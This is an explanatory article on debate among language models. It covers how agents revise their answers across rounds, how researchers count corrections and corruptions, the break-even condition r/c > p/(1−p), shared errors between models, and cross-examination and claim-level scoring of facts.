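# How debate among language models corrects errors and introduces new ones

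## How a debate among language models works and what counts as an error

In a debate among language models, two or more models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, usually over several rounds. Each participating model is called an agent, and several agents may be copies of one model. Researchers use debates mainly to get more accurate answers from models without retraining them. Debates can also introduce errors, since an agent that started with the right answer may give it up after reading a wrong one.

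Suppose two agents must say in which year the Suez Canal opened. Agent A answers 1869 and cites the opening ceremony in November of that year. Agent B answers 1859 because work on the canal began that April. Each agent then reads the other's answer. A keeps 1869 and replies that B has given the year digging started. B checks its reason against the question and changes its answer to 1869. This change is a correction, a move from a wrong answer to the right one between rounds. If A had instead changed to 1859 while B kept its answer, the two agents would still have agreed, but A's change would have been a corruption, a move from the right answer to a wrong one.

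### The revise-and-vote procedure

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that much later work copies. Most of its experiments used three copies of an early ChatGPT model. In round 0 each copy, or agent, receives only the question and brief instructions. For most tasks, the agent must give its final answer in a fixed form that a program can extract. For some, including the mathematics word problems, it must also explain its reasoning. Text generation involves random sampling, so copies of one model often give different answers to the same question.

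A program then builds a new prompt for each agent. For mathematics problems, this prompt contains the other agents' solutions, an instruction to use them "as additional information", the original problem and a request for an updated answer. It includes no request for criticism or a list of errors, so each agent decides whether to check the solutions. Du and colleagues found that prompts which encouraged agents to stick to their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

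All agents revise at the same time, the program collects the revised answers, and the cycle repeats for a set number of rounds. A majority vote over the last answers settles the result. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write the procedure out formally. In slightly simplified notation, let q be the question, M(i) the model behind agent i, and r(i, t) the full response of agent i in round t, reasoning included. With N agents and T rounds of revision:

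- Round 0: r(i, 0) = M(i)[ q ]
- Round t, for t = 1 to T: r(i, t) = M(i)[ q, r(i, t−1), and r(j, t−1) for every other agent j ]
- Result: the most common answer among r(1, T), …, r(N, T)

Two simpler methods are special cases of this rule. With T = 0, the agents exchange nothing and the rule reduces to a majority vote. Removing the other agents' responses from the second line gives solo revision, in which an agent tries again without seeing anyone else's answer. A debate justifies its extra computation only if it beats both methods. Three agents with two rounds of revision need nine responses where a single agent needs one, and the later prompts are longer. Because agents revise simultaneously, two agents that disagree can each adopt the other's answer and still disagree. With only two agents, a vote cannot break a tie.

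Du and colleagues print a debate that illustrates the rule. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies; the agents must find the total. The second agent gets 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 at once and never changes its answer. The first agent arrives at 40 rubies by trial and error and answers 225. After reading the other solution, it adopts the figure of 140 rubies but subtracts 35 from the number of emeralds, which gives 560. This is a failed revision, a change from one wrong answer to another. The first agent reaches 595 in the next round, so the final answers alone don't show the failed revision.

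On 100 arithmetic expressions of six numbers each, Du and colleagues measured 67% accuracy for a single agent, 69% for a majority vote without debate, and 82% after debate. Wynn and colleagues ran the same procedure with newer and more varied models, and accuracy fell in many of their groups.

### Assigned sides and outside judges

In the procedure above, each agent starts from its own answer, so if all of them make the same mistake in round 0, none has a reason to object. Some researchers therefore assign the sides. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), one agent takes the affirmative side, a second is told to disagree with it, and a third model acts as judge. One test question is how many turns a circle makes when it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. Dividing one circumference by the other gives 3, and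 a single model that reviewed its own work confirmed that figure. In the debate, the second agent objected that the small circle also makes one turn by travelling around the large one, and the judge accepted the correct answer, 4.

Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, use debate to check summaries. They assign half of their agents the position that a summary is faithful to its source and the other half the position that it is not, regardless of what each model would have answered unprompted. They do this because a single model, when told that a summary contains an error, can often produce a correct argument that it did not find on its own. The drawback is that some agents must begin by defending a false position. Because the opening positions don't reflect the models' own judgments, the outcome depends on how well the later rounds separate good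 arguments from bad ones.

The older idea is a debate decided by an outside judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems whose work is too difficult for a person to check directly. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has an incentive to find flaws in the other's case. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds better to the judge until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not need to think of passports, because Alice had a reason to raise the problem.

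The proposal rests on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues support partly with a counting example. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below a million. The judge cannot count them, but can add and can test whether a given number is prime. Alice must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts is false too, and Bob identifies it. Alice then splits that half, and after about twenty such steps the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge tests. In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick checks can verify supplied solutions to problems in the class NP, while a debate between ideal players lets that judge decide problems in PSPACE, a class most theorists believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy and list reasons it might fail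 in practice. Judges may believe what they already wanted to hear or may not follow the argument, and some questions depend on many small pieces of evidence that are hard to combine in a single line of argument.

The original debate experiment used images because language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, according to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. Two programs revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge program, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. In later tests with language models as debaters, debate helped judges less consistently.

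In the game of Irving and colleagues, an agent that switches its line of argument admits defeat, whereas in the revise-and-vote procedure, an agent corrects an error by switching.

### Why an exchange might remove errors

One reason to expect debate to correct errors is that agents that err independently often fail on different questions. If three agents each answer correctly 70% of the time and err independently, at least two of them are right in 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of cases. Disagreement also shows which points need rechecking. Du and colleagues found that copies of their model tended to give different answers when the model was uncertain. When it was confident, they tended to give the same answer and were hard to persuade to change it. But if the agents always fail on the same questions, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the agents never discuss an error they all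 make confidently.

Different models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of it surely reflects the questions, since a well-made wrong option can mislead anyone. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the errors of human forecasters typically have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3.

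More recent models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, and the models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, above the average model (about 75%) but below the best one (90.5%). At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote misses it. That conclusion is too strong, because fifteen agents guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. A debate needs an agent that can give a reason for the right answer, and these figures do not measure how often there was one.

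The other reason to expect corrections is that a flaw may be easier to spot than to avoid. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the individual steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. On all but a few problems, the share of steps they judged correctly exceeded the share they had got right. A checker that approved every step would only match that second share, so the models were detecting real errors. Models show a similar gap with facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a non-existent disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with enough training, which suggests that another agent's answer helps most with facts a model has half learned.

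Models correct errors more readily in someone else's text than in their own, which is a reason to have a second agent check a model's work. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Averaged over 14 models, the recovery rate was 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. In a debate, each agent sees the others' answers as someone else's text. Two other results weaken this case for a second agent. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them as external text, the models corrected them in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Adding the word "Wait" after a planted error also removed most of the blind spot for errors in the model's own reply, without a second agent.

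Both reasons also assume that an agent changes its answer if and only if it has met a better argument. Du and colleagues describe their agents as rather "agreeable", perhaps a result of training on human feedback. An agent conforms when it changes its answer because others hold a different one, whatever their reasons. Conformity produces corrections when most of the other agents are right and corruptions when most are wrong.

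### Three kinds of contradiction

Two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true. *Generating Prototypes for Contradiction Detection Using Large Language Models and Linguistic Rules* (2023) adds the assumption that both refer to the same fact or event, even if the text doesn't say so. A guideline for human annotators in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) gives the example that Mary is on holiday in Florida and that Mary is at the office, working. These statements contradict each other only if they describe the same Mary on the same day. In a debate, it helps to separate contradictions by what would settle them.

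A **factual discrepancy** occurs when two statements about the world, or a statement and a source, cannot both be right. For example, one agent might say the Suez Canal opened in 1869 and another that it opened in 1859. Reasoning from the two statements alone cannot show which date is right, so the agents need evidence. Agents without access to documents have only what they learned in training.

A **logical inconsistency** is a set of statements that cannot all be true, or a conclusion that does not follow from its premises. The agent that counted 40 rubies had also accepted that there were 175 diamonds and 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, which makes 140 rubies. A reader can find this error from the text alone, and the agent that made it could have done so too.

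An **ambiguous definition** is a term or phrase whose reasonable readings lead to different answers. If the question had asked when the Suez Canal was "built", both 1859 and 1869 would have been defensible, and the agents would have had no fact to dispute. Koupaee and colleagues give the example of a news summary that says the German chancellor Angela Merkel spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that she spoke after Trump's comments on climate change and after Brexit itself, which the source article supports, or that Trump had commented on both subjects, which it does not support. They call a summary ambiguous only if each reading is plausible given the source and the readings lead to opposite verdicts. Evidence does not resolve such a dispute until the agents have agreed on what the words mean.

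### Agreement, consistency and truth

People easily mistake the absence of contradiction for correctness because they use "consistent" for several different relations. One is agreement between agents, which means only that their answers match, whether or not their reasons do. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) describe three agents that all correctly recommend the drug atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but give mutually exclusive explanations of how it works. In Wang and Yang's tests on medical questions, a round of debate made the reasoning of agreeing agents slightly less alike.

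An agent's consistency with itself is a separate matter. Davidson and colleagues found that models could contradict themselves after the researchers changed one of their invented facts and trained the models on the new version. The models gave the new answer to an open question, but when asked to check a proposed answer, they often confirmed both the new one and the old one. Such an agent could give the current fact in round 0 and then accept the outdated one from another agent. A perfectly self-consistent agent can still be wrong. For example, an agent that wrongly dates the canal's opening to 1859 can build an entire history of the canal around that year without contradicting itself.

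Researchers who study summaries call a statement faithful if the source document supports it, whether or not it is true. If a guidebook misprints the year of the canal's opening as 1896, a summary that repeats the mistake is faithful but false, and correcting the year to 1869 would make it true but unfaithful. Which version counts as an error depends on the task, and an experimenter has to decide this before the debate starts.

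Two debates printed by Du and colleagues end with all the agents agreeing on a wrong answer. In one, a concertgoer overstates the size of an audience by 20%, reporting 48 people, and the agents must find the real number. The first agent correctly solves 1.2 × x = 48 and gets 40. The second takes 20% off 48 and gets 38.4. In the next round, the first agent criticises the second's reading of the percentage but, in the same response, abandons its own correct answer and adopts the second's calculation. Both finish on 38, rounded from 38.4.

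In the other debate, neither agent ever gives the right answer. In the problem, Jack has 60 dishes and half as many socks, while Peter has twice as many socks as Jack and half as many dishes. Both agents correctly work out that Jack has 60 dishes and 30 socks and that Peter has 30 dishes and 60 socks. Both then add only three of the four numbers, 60 + 30 + 30, and answer 120 instead of 180. They repeat this total in every later round, each noting that it agrees with the other.

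## Counting the errors made and corrected between rounds

An experimenter who knows the right answer to a question can compare each agent's answer in one round with its answer in the next. Each pair of answers falls into one of five categories.

| Answer in one round | Answer in the next | Name | Change in the number of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right answer kept | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Corruption | −1 |
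| Wrong | Right | Correction | +1 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Failed revision | 0 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Error kept | 0 |

In the debate about the chest of gems, the first agent made a failed revision and then a correction, while the second kept its right answer twice. The experimenter has to store the answers themselves to tell a failed revision from a kept error, because a record of "wrong" followed by "wrong" fits both. The count also depends on a rule for when two answers are the same. A program that compares text strictly treats a change from 3/4 to 0.75 as a revision.

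Comparing accuracy before and after a debate shows only the difference between corrections and corruptions. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, counted each separately for the majority answer of three copies of one model. On 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, the majority of three GLM-4.6 agents was right 152 times before the debate and 151 times after it. The net change of one came from 5 corrections and 6 losses. The rate at which agents revise their answers doesn't show how many right answers are lost either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate (71% and 73%), but Llama's groups lost 8.5% of their right majorities and Sonnet's lost about 2%.

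Readers can rarely work out from published totals how many errors were corrected and how many were introduced. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses the example of a well-known result by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 word problems at first and only 183 after reviewing its own work. GPT-4 could have corrupted 8 correct answers and corrected none of the 9 wrong ones, corrupted 17 and corrected all 9, or done anything in between.

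Counts of errors and corrections also differ between single agents and groups. In a group of three, the majority answer stays right if the number of right agents drops from three to two, but a drop from two to one can make it wrong.

### When another round raises accuracy

Let p be the share of answers that are right. Let r be the correction rate, the share of wrong answers that become right in the next round, and c the corruption rate, the share of right answers that become wrong. After the round, the right answers consist of those that were right and stayed right, p(1 − c), and those that were wrong and became right, (1 − p)r:

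p(next) = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)r

Subtracting p from both sides gives the change in accuracy, (1 − p)r − pc. A round therefore raises accuracy when (1 − p)r is larger than pc, or, after dividing both by c(1 − p), when

r / c > p / (1 − p)

Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right and agents correct 30% of the wrong ones, a gain of 6. If they corrupt 5% of the right ones, they lose 4 and accuracy rises to 0.82. If they corrupt 10%, they lose 8 and accuracy falls to 0.78. When initial accuracy is 0.80, accuracy rises only if the correction rate is more than four times the corruption rate. The ratio is six in the first case and three in the second.

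To improve accuracy, the correction rate must be more than 3 times the corruption rate at p = 0.75 and more than 19 times at p = 0.95. The correction rate can't exceed 100%, so Reitich points out that at 95% accuracy, any corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, will lower accuracy. A procedure that helps a weak model can thus harm a strong one even if both rates stay the same.

In Reitich's own experiment, two models solved the same 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again after reading each other's worked solutions. Llama 3.2, a small open model, fell from 83.8% accuracy to 67.4%. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones. A Mistral model rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, correcting 263 of 327 wrong answers and losing 10 of 173 right ones. To avoid losing accuracy, Llama needed a correction rate 5.2 times its corruption rate, but its ratio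 was only 1.5. Mistral needed a ratio of only about 0.5 because it started with so few right answers, and it reached almost 14.

*HCP-MAD* (2026) reports figures that allow the same calculation for full debates, treating each debate as a single step. In ordinary debates on MMLU, an older and easier exam, 66.81% of answers were right before and after, 14.85% went from right to wrong, 6.11% went from wrong to right and 12.23% stayed wrong. Starting accuracy was 81.7%, the correction rate was 33% and the corruption rate was 18%. The ratio of correction to corruption was 1.8, well below the 4.5 needed to keep accuracy from falling, and accuracy dropped to 72.9%. Wynn and colleagues also counted more corruptions than corrections. The new debate method proposed in *HCP-MAD* raised accuracy from 81.1% to 86.3% with a similar correction rate of 34%. Its advantage over ordinary debate on this benchmark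 came almost entirely from its lower corruption rate of 1.4%.

If the two rates stay constant, accuracy settles where gains and losses cancel. Setting (1 − p)r equal to pc and solving for p gives the resting point:

p(rest) = r / (r + c)

In the worked example, the resting point is 0.857 with a corruption rate of 0.05 and 0.75 with a rate of 0.10. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the resting point by 1 − r − c. At the lower corruption rate that factor is 0.65, and accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.82, 0.833 and 0.841, so each round adds less than the one before. The resting point does not depend on the starting accuracy, so enough rounds would bring low and high starting accuracies to the same level.

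Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result for solo revision in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They used two rates from the earlier *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024): how often a model keeps a right answer and how often it fixes a wrong one. They measured both rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy in the next several. The predictions closely followed the measured accuracy over five rounds. When they gave Llama 3 8B sets of initial answers that were 0%, 20% and so on up to 100% right, its accuracy converged on the same final value each time.

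### Why the rates do not stay fixed

In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the model saw only the question and its own last answer, so it had the same kind of information in every round. For Llama 3 8B, both rates stayed nearly constant. In a debate, each agent also reads the other agents' answers, which change between rounds. In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a majority with the right answer ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a majority with a wrong answer abandoned that answer in only 3.6% to 34.4% of cases, depending on the model.

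The correction rate thus rises as more agents are right, and the corruption rate falls. A debate tends towards a unanimous right answer if most agents are right at the start, and towards a unanimous wrong one if most are wrong. Accuracy then no longer has a single resting point, and the final accuracy depends heavily on the starting accuracy.

The timing of losses also conflicts with constant rates. Li and colleagues recorded 253 debates, out of 6,925, in which a correct majority had become wrong by the end. The majority first became wrong in round 1 in 149 of these debates, in round 2 in 47 and in round 3 in 57. A constant corruption rate would have spread the losses almost evenly across the rounds.

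Rates also differ between easy and hard questions. Reitich's arithmetic problems had five depths of nesting. When the mix of depths stayed the same, predictions of accuracy on new problems that used one pair of rates for all depths were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. On tests with only one depth, they were off by an average of 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each depth reduced this to 3.8.

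*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that a stronger model's errors may be harder to fix. Results from Li and colleagues fit this idea. When they raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, from low to medium, how often the majority was right before debate rose from 69.2% to 74.6%. The correction rate fell from 16.0% to 12.2%, and the corruption rate fell from 3.1% to 2.2%. Using a better model's accuracy in the formula therefore requires new correction and corruption rates too.

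Correction and corruption rates depend on what the agent reads, even for the same model and tasks. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that had already passed their tests. The model broke 28 when given only the task and its program, and 100 when also given material written by a Mistral model. Anyone who quotes either rate therefore has to state the model, the prompt, the questions and the material given to the agents.

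### Noticing an error and correcting it

To correct an error, an agent must abandon its wrong answer and then find the right one. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) measured these two steps separately. They treat any change of answer as a sign that the agent noticed a problem, then check whether the new answer is right. They acknowledge that this measure is rough, because an answer can also change through chance, a fresh calculation or a difference in formatting.

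They ran the procedure of Du and colleagues with three copies of a model, each answering five times, including round 0. The five models were GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, gpt-oss-120b, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's very small Llama 3.2 1B. None of them is a current flagship, and the researchers switched off Gemini's extended reasoning. The questions came from four benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), the harder part of MATH-500 (competition-style mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and AIME (a demanding American mathematics contest). The researchers ran each experiment three times. They set the models to choose the most likely words instead of sampling at random, so the copies probably disagreed less than in the original study.

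| Model and benchmark | Chance of revising per round | Revisions that ended wrong | Accuracy, first to last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 11.9% | 93.7% | 42.0% to 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, MATH-500 | 13.4% | 80.3% | 67.4% to 66.2% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 9.2% | 78.7% | 75.9% to 74.9% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA Diamond | 8.4% | 66.9% | 66.4% to 66.4% |
| GPT-4.1, AIME | 21.0% | 84.2% | 36.7% to 45.2% |
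| gpt-oss-120b, MATH-500 | 3.1% | 73.1% | 80.2% to 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MATH-500 | 1.3% | 64.4% | 79.4% to 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPQA Diamond | 1.7% | 53.5% | 68.6% to 74.1% |

How often the models revised their answers varied far more than how often those revisions succeeded. On MATH-500, GPT-4.1 revised seven times as often as Gemini, although the two began with similar accuracy. The gap was similar when each model reviewed its own answer without debate (10.2% against 1.2%), which suggests that it comes from the models themselves and not from how they react to one another. GPT-4.1 also revised more than twice as often on AIME as on the two easier benchmarks. Most revisions ended in a wrong answer (53% to 94%) in all eight debate experiments and in the six solo experiments with enough revisions to count.

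GPT-4.1 gained 8.5 points in Nilayam and colleagues' AIME debate, even though it revised more often there than in any other debate and 84% of its revisions ended wrong. This contradicts their conclusion that adding agents or rounds cannot improve expected accuracy when most revisions end wrong and revisions are reasonably common.

The contest had 60 problems, so three agents and three runs produced 540 answers per round. The number of right answers rose from 198 to 244, although the table of changes shows that only 68 of the 431 revisions over the whole debate ended right and 363 ended wrong. A net gain of 46 from 68 corrections implies about 22 corruptions, so some 340 revisions replaced one wrong answer with another. Those revisions used computation but did not lower accuracy. (The split is approximate because about 100 of the 2,160 transitions between rounds involved an answer that the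 program could not read.) GPT-4.1 also started at a low accuracy of 36.7%, and at that level a round brings a gain once the correction rate exceeds about 0.6 times the corruption rate.

GPT-4.1 began at 91.3% accuracy on 100 GSM8K word problems and finished at 90.7%. Nilayam and colleagues argue that current models do not reproduce the gains Du and colleagues found with an early ChatGPT model because few wrong answers remain to correct. A second reason is that, under the break-even condition, debate starting at 91.3% improves accuracy only if the correction rate is more than ten times the corruption rate.

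### Checking the counts against the accuracy

A revision that ends in a wrong answer does harm only if it started from a right one. Nilayam and colleagues state that under 2% of revisions start from a right answer, and they put the harmful ones in the same category as failed revisions. The 2% figure cannot be correct for Llama 3.2 1B, because that model's score fell by nine points.

The published percentages imply 900 Llama answers per round, of which 378 were right at the start and 297 at the end. These are individual agents' answers, not majority votes. The final AIME score of 45.19%, for example, equals 244 out of 540 answers but matches no whole number out of 180 votes. If two per cent of Llama's 426 revisions were corruptions, there would be about eight, too few to produce a net loss of 81 right answers. Because 27 revisions ended right, about 108 right answers must have been lost, or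 a quarter of the revisions.

The program failed to read too few answers to account for the difference. A right answer followed by an unreadable one lowers accuracy without counting as a revision, but Llama's revision rate implies that the researchers excluded only about 17 of 3,600 changes for this reason. Even if every one of those changes lost a right answer, revisions would still have replaced 91 right answers with wrong ones, or 21% of the total. The same calculation for GPT-4.1 nano on MATH-500 gives at least 17%.

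In the main result, Llama and GPT-4.1 had similar shares of revisions that ended wrong on AIME, at 94% and 84%. But roughly 27% of Llama's wrong-ending revisions replaced a right answer, compared with about 6% of GPT-4.1's.

Unreadable answers do affect results elsewhere in the same data. Gemini gained 97 right answers on GPQA Diamond, but only 54 of its revisions ended in a right answer, so at least 43 of the new right answers must have replaced answers that the program could not read. Close to half of Gemini's 5.4-point gain may therefore come from putting answers in a readable form rather than from choosing better ones.

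Group counts have a similar gap when a vote produces no clear majority. With gpt-oss-20b at low effort, Li and colleagues counted 78 corrections and 43 losses, a net gain of 35. But correct majorities rose by 81, from 1,384 to 1,465 out of 2,000, because debate also produced correct majorities in another 46 votes that had begun without one. In their test of Mistral Small 4 on GPQA, four questions had no valid initial majority, and leaving them out turned a net gain of one into a net loss of one. A complete table of changes also needs a row for unreadable or undecided answers and votes.

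### What answer-level counts miss

An agent can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. In the gem problem, an agent that wrongly counted 130 rubies and 290 emeralds would still get the right total of 595, because the two mistakes cancel. If it then corrected the rubies to 140 but kept the 290 emeralds, it would answer 605. This change would appear in the table as a corruption, even though the agent had fixed one of its two errors. Wang and Yang's three agents, which agreed on atropine for incompatible reasons, would all count as having kept a right answer.

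Some researchers therefore score the reasoning separately. *The Confident Liar* (2026) describes debates with open-ended arguments and no reference text to compare them with. A separate language model receives everything the agent saw and rates the agent's response on fixed criteria, including whether explicit steps connect the evidence to the conclusion and whether the agent kept to its assigned role. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* also rates the quality of each opinion and checks whether agents follow the highly rated ones. Such ratings can distinguish an agent that was persuaded by a good argument from one that reached the right answer by copying, but they add the rating model's mistakes to the measurement.

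Another difficulty with long texts is that a single verdict of right or wrong can't show partial progress. Suppose a summary contains ten claims, four of them false, and a revision corrects three of the false claims but makes one true claim false. The summary now has eight true claims instead of six, but both versions count as wrong under a rule that accepts only flawless texts.

The remedy is to apply the same accounting to each claim. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) does so for a system in which a checker flags doubtful claims and supplies a reference value, and a model then rewrites them. Its two rates split into parts that an experimenter can measure separately:

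- r = (share of wrong claims that the checker flags) × (share of those that the rewrite repairs)
- c = (share of right claims that the checker flags by mistake) × (share of those that the rewrite breaks)

If a checker flags 90% of wrong claims but the model can repair only one in twenty of those flagged, 4.5% of the wrong claims get corrected. Something close to this happens when the checker flags a wrong claim about an obscure fact without giving the correct value. A model that never learned the fact has almost no chance of producing it on a second attempt, so better detection alone barely improves accuracy.

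## Factual discrepancies: what debate catches and what it loses

Suppose two agents each write a short biography of Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French diplomat behind the Suez Canal. Agent A correctly gives his birthplace as Versailles, and agent B gives it as Paris. After reading A's text, B may correct Paris to Versailles. Both agents may instead omit the birthplace, which removes a true statement along with the false one. Or A may switch to Paris, leaving both biographies wrong. Du and colleagues describe all three outcomes in their experiments. Their agents often omitted facts they disagreed on, and when they settled on one version, it was usually more accurate but not always correct.

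Agents in a debate can reach agreement by correcting an error, dropping a fact or adopting the same error. The number of discrepancies left afterward therefore doesn't show how often each of these happened.

### Errors that produce no discrepancy

If both agents make the common mistake of writing that de Lesseps was an engineer, neither has a reason to check it, because their texts agree. Using models from different companies may not help. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one large exam. On 99.87% of those questions, they chose the same wrong option, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two. If these models debated, they would start out agreeing on almost all the questions they both got wrong.

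Debate can also increase the number of errors that agents share. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, comparing debates among three copies of a model with solo revision over the same number of rounds. On questions with a known, non-numeric answer, all three agents ended on a wrong answer together more often after debate, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Accuracy still rose slightly compared with a majority vote on the first answers, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the increase in errors that disagreement among the agents could no longer reveal.

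### Creating a disagreement on purpose

When no model disputes a false claim, questions about related facts may still expose it. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) borrowed this idea from courtroom cross-examination. One model, the examinee, makes a claim. A second model, the examiner, writes questions about it, which the examinee answers one at a time. The examiner can then ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before it declares the claim correct or incorrect.

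In one examination, the claim was that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the examinee named Hymenaeus and described Hera as the goddess of marriage and the wife of Zeus. The examiner rejected the claim. The method relies on the examinee contradicting itself, so the examiner doesn't need any knowledge that the examinee lacks. In most of the experiments, the same model played both roles with different prompts.

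Cohen and colleagues tested cross-examination on four sets of factual questions with models that are now several generations old. In the strongest version, ChatGPT examined its own claims three times and rejected a claim if it failed at least two of the examinations. This caught 76% to 84% of the false claims, and 82% to 87% of the rejected claims were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of the false claims.

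Cross-examination fails when the examinee's errors are consistent with each other. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations by hand. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered at least one question wrong. In one example, the examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six). Under questioning, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each vertex. Both statements are true of a cube, so they don't contradict each other. Even a successful examination only identifies a claim as false and doesn't supply the correct fact.

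In the more recent *CSMAD* (2026), Gupta, Verma and colleagues at Amazon have a model write the opposing claim in advance. For a statement such as "Chairs with cotton seats are durable", the model writes both a natural opposite, for example that such chairs wear out fast, and a plain negation. A separate classifier then checks whether the natural opposite contradicts the original. If it doesn't, the program uses the negation.

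This check matters because models often fail to write a proper contradiction. In a sample of 300, the natural versions contradicted the original claim 78.0% of the time, with rates of 84.5% for claims about qualities and 63.2% for claims with exact numbers. Most of the failures were compatible with the original claim or were about a different product or property. With the check and the fallback, 95.6% of the opposing claims were valid.

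Two copies of a model then judge one claim each. If one copy accepts its claim and the other rejects its own, the matter is settled without debate. If both accept or both reject, they exchange reasons for up to two rounds, and a judge model decides if the conflict remains. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this procedure scored 77.6 on a set of scientific claims, compared with 72.7 for the debate procedure of Du and colleagues. On a set of general yes-or-no questions, it scored 84.3 compared with 80.5. (The scores are F1 values, which combine the share of flagged items that deserved it with the share of deserving items that were flagged, averaged here over true and false claims.)

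When Gupta and colleagues used only plain negations, the score on the yes-or-no questions fell to 79.2, below the score for ordinary debate. A negation only reverses the original statement, whereas the claim that a chair wears out fast gives an agent something new to look for, such as how cotton responds to friction.

The natural opposites can trigger needless debates, though, because two claims that cannot both be true may both be false. If a phone's battery holds 3,500 mAh, an agent should reject both the claim that it holds 5,000 and the claim that it holds 4,000. Both rejections are correct, but they still trigger a debate. A shared error can also prevent a debate that is needed. If a model has firmly learned that de Lesseps was an engineer, one copy will accept that claim and the other will reject its opposite. Because these verdicts are consistent, the procedure ends with the wrong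 answer and no debate.

### Scoring facts one at a time

Like a summary, a biography has to be scored claim by claim. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, break a text into atomic facts, short statements that each convey one piece of information. "De Lesseps, a French diplomat, was born in Versailles in 1805" contains at least four: his nationality, his profession, his birthplace and his year of birth. Sentences written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones, so whole sentences are too large a unit. The score is the text's factual precision:

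precision = atomic facts that the chosen source supports / all atomic facts in the text

A fact counts as "supported" if it agrees with one source, in this case Wikipedia. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from one system and found that annotators had mislabeled three and that one came from an inconsistency within Wikipedia. They also point out that precision does not account for omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

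A debate gives agents an easy way to do this, because deleting a disputed fact ends the dispute. The experimenter therefore needs a second number:

retention = true facts from the earlier text that the later text still contains / true facts in the earlier text

Suppose a biography has 20 atomic facts, 14 true and 6 false. In one debate, the agents delete everything they disagree about, which removes five true facts and five false ones. In another, they keep all the true facts and replace four of the false ones with correct versions.

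| Version | True facts | False facts | Precision | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 14 | 6 | 70% | n/a |
| After deleting disputed facts | 9 | 1 | 90% | 64% |
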